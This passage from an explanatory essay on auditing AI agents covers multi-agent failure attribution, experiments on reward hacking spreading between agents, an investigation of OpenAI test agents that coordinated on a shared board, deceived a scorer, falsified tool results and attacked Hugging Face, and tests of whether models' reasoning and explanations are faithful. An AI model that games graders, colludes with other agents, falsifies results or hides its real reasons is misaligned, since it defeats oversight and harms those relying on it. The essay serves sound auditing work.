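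For the invoice agent, the auditor could add 100 traces with known double payments to the ones the detector reads and count how many it flags. Suppose the detector flags 90 of them in May but only 70 in June, after an update to its model. If the number of confirmed double payments in the real traces also falls from 90 to 70, the invoice agent has probably not improved.

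## Auditing several agents that act together

Suppose the software firm replaces the single invoice agent with three. A reader copies the details of each invoice into a form, a matcher compares the form with the purchase order and the goods receipt, and a payer sends the money. Each agent has a smaller job and is easier to test than the original. But the manufacturer needs each delivery to be paid for at most once, and the agents can break that rule even if each does its own job correctly.

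### A double payment without a faulty agent

In March, the company pays invoice 5518 for €6,400. The supplier then notices a wrong tax number on it and sends a corrected copy, numbered 5533, with the line "Replaces invoice 5518" at the bottom.

1. The reader copies the supplier, items, quantity, price and invoice number correctly. The form has no field for notes, so the line about 5518 goes no further.
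2. The matcher finds that the form, the order and the receipt agree, and approves the invoice. The receipt is still open because the warehouse often records a delivery in several parts.
3. The payer checks that no earlier payment carries the number 5533, and sends another €6,400.

An auditor who tests the agents separately will pass all three. The reader gets every field right. The matcher's test cases are completed forms, which never contain notes, and the payer's are approved invoices. The gate lets the payment through too, because the documents agree and an employee has confirmed the bank account. The auditor can find the fault only with a test that starts with the supplier's invoice and ends with the bank statement.

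*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. But Davis and colleagues cite a count in which only 3 percent of measures for responsible AI target the full system, while 57.3 percent target the model.

### Other ways to fail together

Information passed between agents can change as well as disappear. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later steps planned with these figures and checked the budget, correcting the cost of food and activities but not the hotel total.

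Two agents may also both be authorized to do something that should happen only once. If the payer is slow to confirm a payment, the matcher may send the approval again under a new reference, and a second copy of the payer may act on it. The supplier then gets the money twice, even though each copy followed its instructions to pay each reference once.

In a loop, the agents keep running without finishing the task. The matcher returns an unclear form to the reader, which rereads the same blurred scan and sends back the same form, so the invoice is neither paid nor flagged.

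Adding an agent to check the others helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose the reader and a second reader each misread 1 percent of invoices. If their errors are independent, both will misread about one invoice in 10,000. If they run on the same model and misread the same invoices, the second reader catches none of the errors, and about 100 wrong forms a month get through. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports related failures in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

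Much of the research classifies such failures with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the taxonomy's three broad categories: poor system design, such as a missing stopping condition; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and inadequate checking of results.

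An auditor can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but how often each failure occurs depends on the system. In its own runs, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) recorded rates of 15.7 percent for repeated steps and 0.8 percent for withheld information, the failure mode closest to the missing note on invoice 5533. Withheld information is probably also harder to notice than a repeated step, because the missing message does not appear in the trace.

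MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace. If the manufacturer bought the reader from another company, the reader would have its own private records and a different owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a separate taxonomy for this situation, with failures that have no counterpart in MAST, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. Jenkins and colleagues add that the logs an investigator needs may belong to someone else, so the manufacturer should settle access in the contract.

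### Mapping and testing the whole system

The auditor starts by listing what each agent can read, write and do. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a message channel, whether or not anyone intended it as one.

| Agent | Can read | Can write | Can do outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Supplier emails and invoices | Forms | Nothing |
| Matcher | Forms, orders, receipts, shared notes | Approvals, shared notes | Nothing |
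| Payer | Approvals, payment log, shared notes | Payment log | Send money |

The auditor then follows paths through the table. The reader can't pay anyone, but text in a supplier's invoice can pass into the form, influence the approval and so cause a payment. There are n(n − 1) possible one-way channels between n agents, so three agents have six and twenty have 380. Jenkins and colleagues expect some systems to have more interacting parts than a human analyst can reason about, so auditors may need AI to help with the map.

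Next, the auditor states the properties of the whole system, in temporal logic if a tool will check them. It helps to list what each agent assumes about its inputs and find which agent guarantees each assumption. The payer assumes that an approved invoice is for a delivery the company hasn't paid for, but the matcher guarantees only that three documents agree. By finding that no agent guarantees the payer's assumption, the auditor has found the fault behind invoice 5533 without running a test.

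Ordinary software can check some guarantees at each handoff. *Maat* (2026) describes checks that every required field is present and that names and other identifiers stay the same from one agent to the next. These checks would stop a form if the supplier had changed, but they would catch the missing note only if the form had a required field for notes.

Each test should be a complete run, from the invoice to the bank. The auditor can also plant an error at each handoff and count how often a later agent catches it. Davis and colleagues list integration faults from aerospace that suggest further cases: steps in the wrong order, safety margins that shrink when someone adds or removes a component, warnings that don't reach the right person, and unexpected inputs. For the invoice system, the auditor could deliver the same approval twice, or shut down the payer between the payment and its confirmation.

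Updates add to the number of combinations an auditor could test. If each of the three agents has two versions in use, there are eight combinations, and with ten agents there would be 1,024. The auditor can sensibly begin with agents that exchange messages directly. The limit from the rule of three applies only to the combination that ran, so three hundred clean runs of each agent alone give no limit on the failure rate of the three together.

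### Assigning a failure to an agent and a step

When a test fails, the software firm needs to know what to repair. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the decisive error. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i. The decisive step is

i* = the smallest i for which τ⁽ⁱ⁾ succeeds

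and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. For invoice 5533, this is the reader at step 1, assuming that the matcher would have flagged the invoice if it had seen the note.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which assigns the failure to a later step if the agent at that step had the explicit job of catching the error and missed it. If the payer's instructions made it responsible for preventing duplicates, the blame would move from step 1 to step 3. Neither rule can assign blame to the engineer who left notes off the form, because both choose only among the steps in the trace. Auditors should therefore state in their report which rule they used and list design faults separately.

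Researchers test automatic failure attribution on failed runs that people have already labelled. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is coarser, since an agent may act many times in one run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the first benchmark, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), with logs they collected from 127 multi-agent systems. Later methods have scored higher than theirs, most recently the method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026).

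| Benchmark | Failed runs | Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Best result in May 2025, since overtaken | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184 | Liao and colleagues, October 2026, both parts combined | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Who&When | 184 | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Chen and colleagues, full traces, April 2026 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
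| TraceElephant | 220 | The same, with the option to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | RCTA, August 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash, November 2026 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. On Who&When, CoLFA received the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues did not use it and relied on an older model, GPT-4o. The runs in LongRCA Bench are also much longer, averaging 156 steps.

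CoLFA works backwards from the final result. It collects the steps of the agent that produced the result, then follows handoffs and repeated numbers, identifiers and phrases to earlier steps by other agents. A language model reads these steps in detail, with a short outline of the rest, and picks the decisive one. With GLM-5.3-Flash, this selection raised step accuracy on Who&When to 46.7 percent, from 39.1 percent when the same model read the complete record. On invoice 5533, the note about 5518 never recurs, so CoLFA would have no repeated text to follow, but the handoff from the reader would still lead back to the original invoice.

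Loops need separate treatment because they don't pass along wrong information. Liao and colleagues find them by searching for repeated attempts at the same unresolved goal. Without that search, their step accuracy on the larger part of Who&When fell from 50 to 33 percent.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which role and step were responsible for a failure. When two people independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they agreed on the role 66.1 percent of the time and on the exact step only 40.3 percent. In 38.1 percent of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, so a method can lose marks for an answer that a careful person also gave. Agent accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. Always naming the role most often at fault in each source of runs would score 40.3 percent on LongRCA Bench, not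 far below RCTA's 51.1.

The auditor can improve the chance of identifying the step that caused a failure by asking for records that include the agents' inputs and the system's configuration. Chen and colleagues found that step accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent when the trace left these out and held only what the agents wrote. They judged that such logs don't allow a reliable attribution in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases. The invoice system's log should therefore keep what each agent received as well as what it sent.

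Even the best of these methods misses the exact step in more than half of failures, so an auditor should treat its answer as a place to start reading. A better test is to correct the suspected step, rerun the system several times and see whether the failure goes away. Luo and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet tested whether their attributions lead to successful repairs.

### How cheating spreads between agents

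An agent can also copy a violation from another agent. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths of these agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

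Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in teams could also open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

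Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

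Agents can copy a cheat even after it has been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An auditor who finds a violation should therefore check whether other agents can still read it. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

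There are two plausible explanations, and they call for different fixes. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission to cheat. The evidence for this is that 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing any cheat, after reading only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Or the file may give agents a method that works, which would explain why most of them copied even cheats labelled "rejected". Better acceptance checks would remove the permission but leave the working example in the file.

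Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and labelled nothing as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first of two problems, the overall rate rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary commercial work.

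Shared records affect how an auditor should sample. Suppose the manufacturer runs 40 copies of the matcher, which share a file of approved invoices. One copy fills in a missing receipt number with the order number, and the invoice is approved and added to the file. If the auditor tests a copy 300 times with an empty file and finds no violation, the 1 percent limit on the violation rate applies only to copies with an empty file. The auditor also needs runs with the current file, and runs with a violation planted in the file, labelled as accepted in some runs and rejected in others.

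Agents that read each other's work aren't independent samples either. By the correction used earlier for repeated runs, 256 agents with a correlation of 0.1 provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. An auditor will usually learn more from a few agents in each of many separate groups than from many agents in one group, and should sample some agents after they have had time to read each other's work.

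When an auditor finds a violation in a random sample, they should read the traces of every agent that could have seen it. In Vaid's networks, an agent with a cheating neighbour was 22 times as likely to cheat as one without. The auditor has to report these extra traces separately from the random sample, as with deliberately hard test cases.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that on August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to disclose this much. OpenAI also let the outside researchers in voluntarily.

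METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers agreed questions instead of judging a system against stated criteria, but an auditor of many agents would face the same problems of evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The seven questions covered the period from June 26 to July 13, including the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

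The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was suited to showing how the attack worked but would tend to miss agents that knew about it and stayed out. After METR pointed out limitations in the data, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

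OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they worked together to find ways to deceive the automated scorer. The attack grew out of this work and seemed aimed more at getting information about the scorer than at stealing answers. A few agents coordinated many others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received assignments that originated with the same coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. A test of one isolated agent would not have revealed this.

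When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined in. This looks like the imitation in Vaid's experiments, but the evidence is weaker because METR analysed only the agents that used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to recruit. The investigators also could not compare similar agents with and without a cheat in view, as Vaid could.

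The records were also incomplete. Agents exchanged some messages outside them, and many transcripts lacked a small part of the run. About 7 percent of transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A tamper-evident log would not have revealed the falsification, because these entries were false when they were recorded. The investigators couldn't question the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They also didn't learn why so many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, so they don't know whether those agents would eventually have deceived the scorer.

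Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident of detecting one. An auditor in this position could give a random sample of the transcripts to a model from a different developer and have people read those where the two models disagree.

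## Checking that an explanation is true to what the agent did

When a supplier calls about an invoice, the finance clerk usually reads the agent's short explanation instead of its trace. That explanation can be accurate about the documents and still be wrong about why the agent acted. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely sound convincing, and points out that nobody has a true explanation to compare them with. An auditor therefore has to test by experiment whether an explanation is faithful.

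Common definitions of an explanation don't require it to be correct. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from software engineering, all of which depend on whether the information helps someone understand. The paper proposes adding correctness as a requirement.

### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose the agent pays invoice 6230, for €4,180, from Hartmann, a supplier the manufacturer has used for years. Five different things could serve as an explanation of the payment, and each implies something different about what caused it.

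| Kind | Example for invoice 6230 | What it implies about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Amount 0.6, supplier 0.1, date 0.0 | Each input pushed this one output by roughly this much |
| Written reasoning | The text the model produced before it paid | These steps led to the payment |
| After-the-fact account | The agent's answer when the clerk asks why it paid | This reason led to the payment |
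| Trace summary | "Looked up order and receipt, compared amounts, paid" | Very little, except that the omitted events mattered less |
| Counterfactual | "With an amount of €4,680, I would have flagged it" | A different amount would have changed the action |

Feature scores usually come from LIME or SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the real one on small variations of the case. SHAP measures how much each input changes the output when it is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

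A counterfactual explanation is the easiest kind to test because it describes the experiment that would test it. An explanation written after the decision deserves the most suspicion because the model may be guessing from the same transcript an outsider could read.

### Four checks

The auditor can start by splitting the explanation into single statements and looking for each one in the trace. If the agent writes that it looked up the order and the trace contains no look-up, the explanation is false. Chaduvula and colleagues propose packaging every explanation with the trace entries that support it and the results of any tests, which would make this check routine. But if the agent says it paid because the amounts agreed, the auditor can confirm from the trace only that the amounts agreed and that the agent then paid, not that it paid for that reason.

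To test whether an agent acted for the reason it gave, the auditor changes that reason, leaves everything else alone and runs the agent again. In *Would this change your answer?*, for example, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B model to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the team renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was unchanged, so the names had misled the model.

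Next, the auditor changes something the explanation doesn't mention. If the agent's action changes, the explanation has left out a cause. The auditor can't try every factor, so it makes sense to start with those that shouldn't matter under company policy, such as the supplier's name or the day of the week.

The auditor should also repeat the run without changing anything. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that identical inputs can produce different outputs and different explanations, so a single run is weak evidence. If the agent pays an unchanged invoice in 18 of 30 runs, a drop to 15 of 30 after an edit could easily be due to chance. If it pays in all 30 but gives four different reasons, either its reasons vary from run to run or some of the explanations are wrong.

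These experiments can mislead in two ways. An invoice may have both a wrong price and a missing receipt, either of which is enough for a flag. Correcting only the price leaves the flag in place, even though the price was one reason for it. The auditor has to vary the two together to see this. An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. When researchers alter a model's written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it, the broken format alone can change the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that raw results from such tests substantially overestimate the dependence, and corrected for this by comparing them with runs that had neutral filler in place of the reasoning.

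### The supplier's name

For invoice 6230, the agent writes, "Paid because the amount matches the order and the receipt." The trace shows that the agent looked up both the order and the receipt, and the amount on each matches the invoice's €4,180, so the explanation passes the first check.

The auditor then sets up a copy of the agent with no connection to the bank. The gate would stop any mismatched payment, so the auditor counts attempts to pay. The auditor runs the agent 30 times on each of four versions of the invoice. In two versions, the invoice is for €4,680, which is €500 too much. In two, a supplier new to the company replaces Hartmann in every document and database.

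| Attempts to pay, out of 30 | Amounts agree | Invoice is €500 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann | 30 | 28 |
| New supplier | 3 | 1 |

Overcharging by €500 lowers the payment rate by 7 percentage points, while changing the supplier lowers it by 90. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it moves the rate by at least 50 points, and no effect if it moves it by 15 or less. By that standard, the supplier's name determined whether the agent paid, and the amount didn't. The lower row also shows that matching amounts weren't enough without the name.

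The name may be a proxy for something else, so the auditor runs more tests. The agent still tries to pay almost every time when the auditor substitutes the names of two other long-standing suppliers, but it tries in only 4 of 30 runs when the name is Hartmann's and the payment history is empty. The agent evidently treats past payments to a supplier as a reason to pay it again. The software firm now knows what to repair, and the manufacturer knows that only the gate prevents its regular suppliers from overcharging it.

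All this concerns one invoice, so the auditor would repeat the test on a random sample before reporting that the agent's explanations are generally unfaithful. That is affordable, because the investigations by Karvonen and colleagues took 5 to 15 experiments each and cost about $1 to $2 in model use.

### Why feature scores don't diagnose a failed run

In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues reported stable feature rankings for a simple word-based classifier that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work. The correlation between rankings before and after slight changes to the text was 0.86 for this classifier, but only 0.61 for a small neural network. Even a stable ranking isn't necessarily faithful, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

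For agents, the team used 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and 33 web-browsing tasks. GPT-5 judged each trace on six points: whether the agent pursued the right goal, kept to a plan, chose suitable tools, called them correctly, tracked the task's state, and recovered from errors.

On the airline tasks, agents lost track of the state in 52.6 percent of failed runs and 19.4 percent of successful ones. They succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs with this fault and 73.5 percent of runs without it. The sample is small, and its counts are inconsistent. The first two percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the study elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The web tasks are even less informative because the agent completed only two of them.

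The team applied SHAP to the airline runs by reducing each run to six yes-or-no values, one per point, and training a simple model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked the six values by their influence on that model's predictions, and pursuit of the right goal ranked highest. The ranking can't locate a fault in a single run, because two failed runs with the same six values get the same scores, even if one went wrong at step 3 and the other at step 17. The scores also ignore the order of events, so they can't show that a misread booking at step 3 caused a wrong cancellation at step 17. Scores for a single step are more useful if the auditor also knows which actions were available and what the agent had stored by then.

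The six judgements come from the trace, so they can show the step where a fault occurred, but they don't prove that the fault caused the failure. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2 percent) than in failed ones (31.6 percent), perhaps because agents that attempted more complicated things made more small, recoverable mistakes.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

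A model's written reasoning looks like the most direct evidence of why it acted, and researchers have tested it more than any other kind of explanation. In 2023, Turpin and others planted hints in questions and found that models often followed a hint but gave other reasons for their answer. The same year, Lanham and others cut the reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the answer depended on it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), their results suggested that reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

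In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others repeated the hint test on models trained to reason at length. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they used six kinds of hint, and the models disclosed using a hint in well under 20 percent of cases. Rewarding correct answers in training raised the disclosure rate at first, but it soon levelled off.

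It is important to know what such a percentage counts. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) uses, the hints suggest wrong answers, and the test includes only questions that the model gets right without a hint:

acknowledgement rate = (answers that switch to the hint and admit its influence) / (answers that switch to the hint)

If a hint changes 50 of 200 answers and the model's reasoning mentions using the hint in 9 of those 50, the disclosure rate is 18 percent. This rate excludes the 150 answers that the hint didn't change, so a low rate doesn't mean that most of the model's reasoning is false.

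Hint tests may also understate how faithful written reasoning is, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfectly so. The invoice agent probably needs written steps to reconcile one invoice with forty part-deliveries. It doesn't need any to trust a familiar supplier, so its reasoning is least reliable for detecting that kind of bias, which is what an auditor most wants to find.

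*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three faults, and a hint test catches only the first, in which the model settles on an answer early and then writes a justification. In the second, the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Testers look for this by altering or removing the reasoning and checking whether performance falls as expected. In the third, a model could hide information in its choice of words, so rewording the text while keeping its meaning should make the model do worse. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of these tests.

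The newest hint experiments are closer to how agents work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with clues to the user's opinions. One question was about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the user's preference, the team counted how many had reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

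All 15 models stated this less often when the clue came from a tool, although the text of the clue was the same. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning admits it, the share with unrecorded tailoring is

U = F(1 − V)

F ranged from 0.43 to 0.58 across the test conditions. If F were 0.5, a fall in V from 0.6 to 0.2 would double U from 20 to 40 percent of all answers.

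Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A second AI judge confirmed the main pattern but found more admissions for every model, so the exact rates are uncertain. The figures may not apply to invoices, because the questions were about opinions and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves. Still, an agent that gets nearly all its information through tools is in the less favourable condition.

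The reasoning of the most capable models isn't necessarily becoming a better guide to what they did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model tried to work out what Astra had done from its reasoning, its actions or both. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". OpenAI also found that Astra can control the content of its reasoning much better than earlier models.

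In the same tests, monitors that saw the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, which is evidence in favour of reading the reasoning. On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the planted opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so an auditor should compare the reasoning with the answer rather than rely on either alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditing techniques must go beyond examining a model's reasoning.

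After-the-fact accounts have a similarly mixed record. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's account of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. An observer model saw, for example, a patient's details and the tested model's diagnosis, and then predicted the diagnosis for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

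gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of the 30 points available, or 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 tested models had gains between 11 and 37 percent, so each model's explanations carried real information overall. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it violated that principle by swerving into the men.

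Mayne and colleagues also found that models' own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, and infer that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this. They trained each of two small models to predict how edits changed its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. The other model predicted the changes just as well. The two experiments differ in models, training and tasks, so both results could be right. Either way, an auditor can't rely on a published faithfulness rate, because the rate varies with the model and the dataset, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found with earlier models.

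I would treat the agent's written reasoning as leads to investigate. If the agent writes that it is paying the supplier Hartmann because it always has, the auditor should test that immediately. If it writes only about matching amounts, the auditor has learned very little about whether the supplier's identity affected the decision.

### The bouncer problem

A supplier whose invoice the agent has flagged can't run any of these tests and gets only a decision and a reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that this can never be enough to expose a hidden motive. They use the analogy of a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their white shoes. A person can check that their own shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer admits other people in white shoes.

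In the formal version, each case x has permitted features p and hidden features h, and the provider decides with a rule C(p, h) that uses both. To explain a decision, the provider finds a second rule, C′(p), which uses only permitted features and gives the same answer in this one case. It then explains C′ instead of C. Such a rule always exists, because "refuse exactly this case and accept all others" is one, and many others are less obvious. For a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules on the permitted features give the same answer as C in this case, because each rule that does has an opposite that doesn't.

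Le Merrer and Trédan wrote a program that hides the use of a forbidden feature, such as age, in a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of questions. The program deletes each question about age and keeps the branch that the person took. The remaining questions form an explanation that leads to the same decision for that person but never mentions age.

Suppose the invoice agent favours suppliers that buy other products from the software firm. It flags an invoice from a supplier that doesn't, and explains that the delivery reference is missing. This is true, but the supplier has no way of knowing that the agent paid a favoured supplier's invoice that also lacked one.

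Together, those two invoices expose the false explanation. They form what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two cases with the same permitted features but different decisions. Only a rule that depends on a hidden feature can produce such a pair, and every such rule must produce at least one among all possible cases.

Finding a pair of profiles that get different decisions may take many tests. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a German dataset of loan applicants, then replaced four sensitive features in each test profile with those of other applicants. Changing all four altered the decision 4.25 percent of the time, and changing only the field for sex and status altered it 0.27 percent of the time. They calculate that a tester who wants 99 percent confidence needs 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. The earlier formula for clean runs gives about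 107 and 1,704, so their figures are the right order of magnitude, though the exact values are debatable. A provider that discriminated more heavily could be caught with fewer tests.

The proof assumes that the same input always gets the same decision. The invoice agent may pay an invoice in one run and flag the same invoice in the next, so one contradictory pair proves nothing. The auditor has to compare decision rates over repeated runs, as with Hartmann.

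### Which access solves it

More explanations help only if they include the right cases. Suppliers could pool their flagged and paid invoices and look for near-identical pairs, but real invoices usually differ in several ways at once.

Permission to submit chosen inputs is a big improvement, because the auditor can then build the pairs and vary any factor it thinks of. The provider can still interfere by limiting the number of queries, or by recognising artificial invoices and treating them well.

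The trace and the code can reveal the trick. If the agent never looked at the delivery reference before it flagged the invoice, the stated reason is false. The auditor should also find out which program writes the explanation and what information it receives. A program that gets the finished decision and a list of acceptable reasons is a strong warning sign. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, so they can repeat the developers' faithfulness tests. This would prevent a provider from showing only a tidied summary, but the model could still leave the real reason out of its raw reasoning.

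Reading a model's internals has so far helped less than expected. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools that interpret activations and asked it to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the transcript alone. Similar tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to hide something, so they may be better at finding an implanted secret than at explaining an ordinary decision. Altering the activations might have worked better, but the experiment didn't allow the investigator to do so.

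The best access is a working copy of the whole agent, including its memory and tools, that the auditor can edit and rerun without the provider watching. The Hartmann test needed this because the auditor had to empty a payment history. A dishonest provider could hand over a fair copy and keep the biased one in service, so the auditor also needs proof, such as attestation, that the copy matches the agent that pays the suppliers.

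## Testing whether people can use an explanation

Even if the software firm makes the invoice agent's explanations faithful, each one is adequate only for a particular reader with a particular task. A note that a query returned two rows for one supplier shows an engineer what to fix, but it doesn't show the supplier how to get paid. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the reader already knows and is trying to do. Leue and colleagues likewise define an explanation by whether it helps a member of a target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal.

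### Three readers of one decision

The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), led from the Vector Institute in Toronto, lists three questions that people ask about an agent's result: why they got it (cause), how the agent arrived at it (process), and what it means for them (impact).

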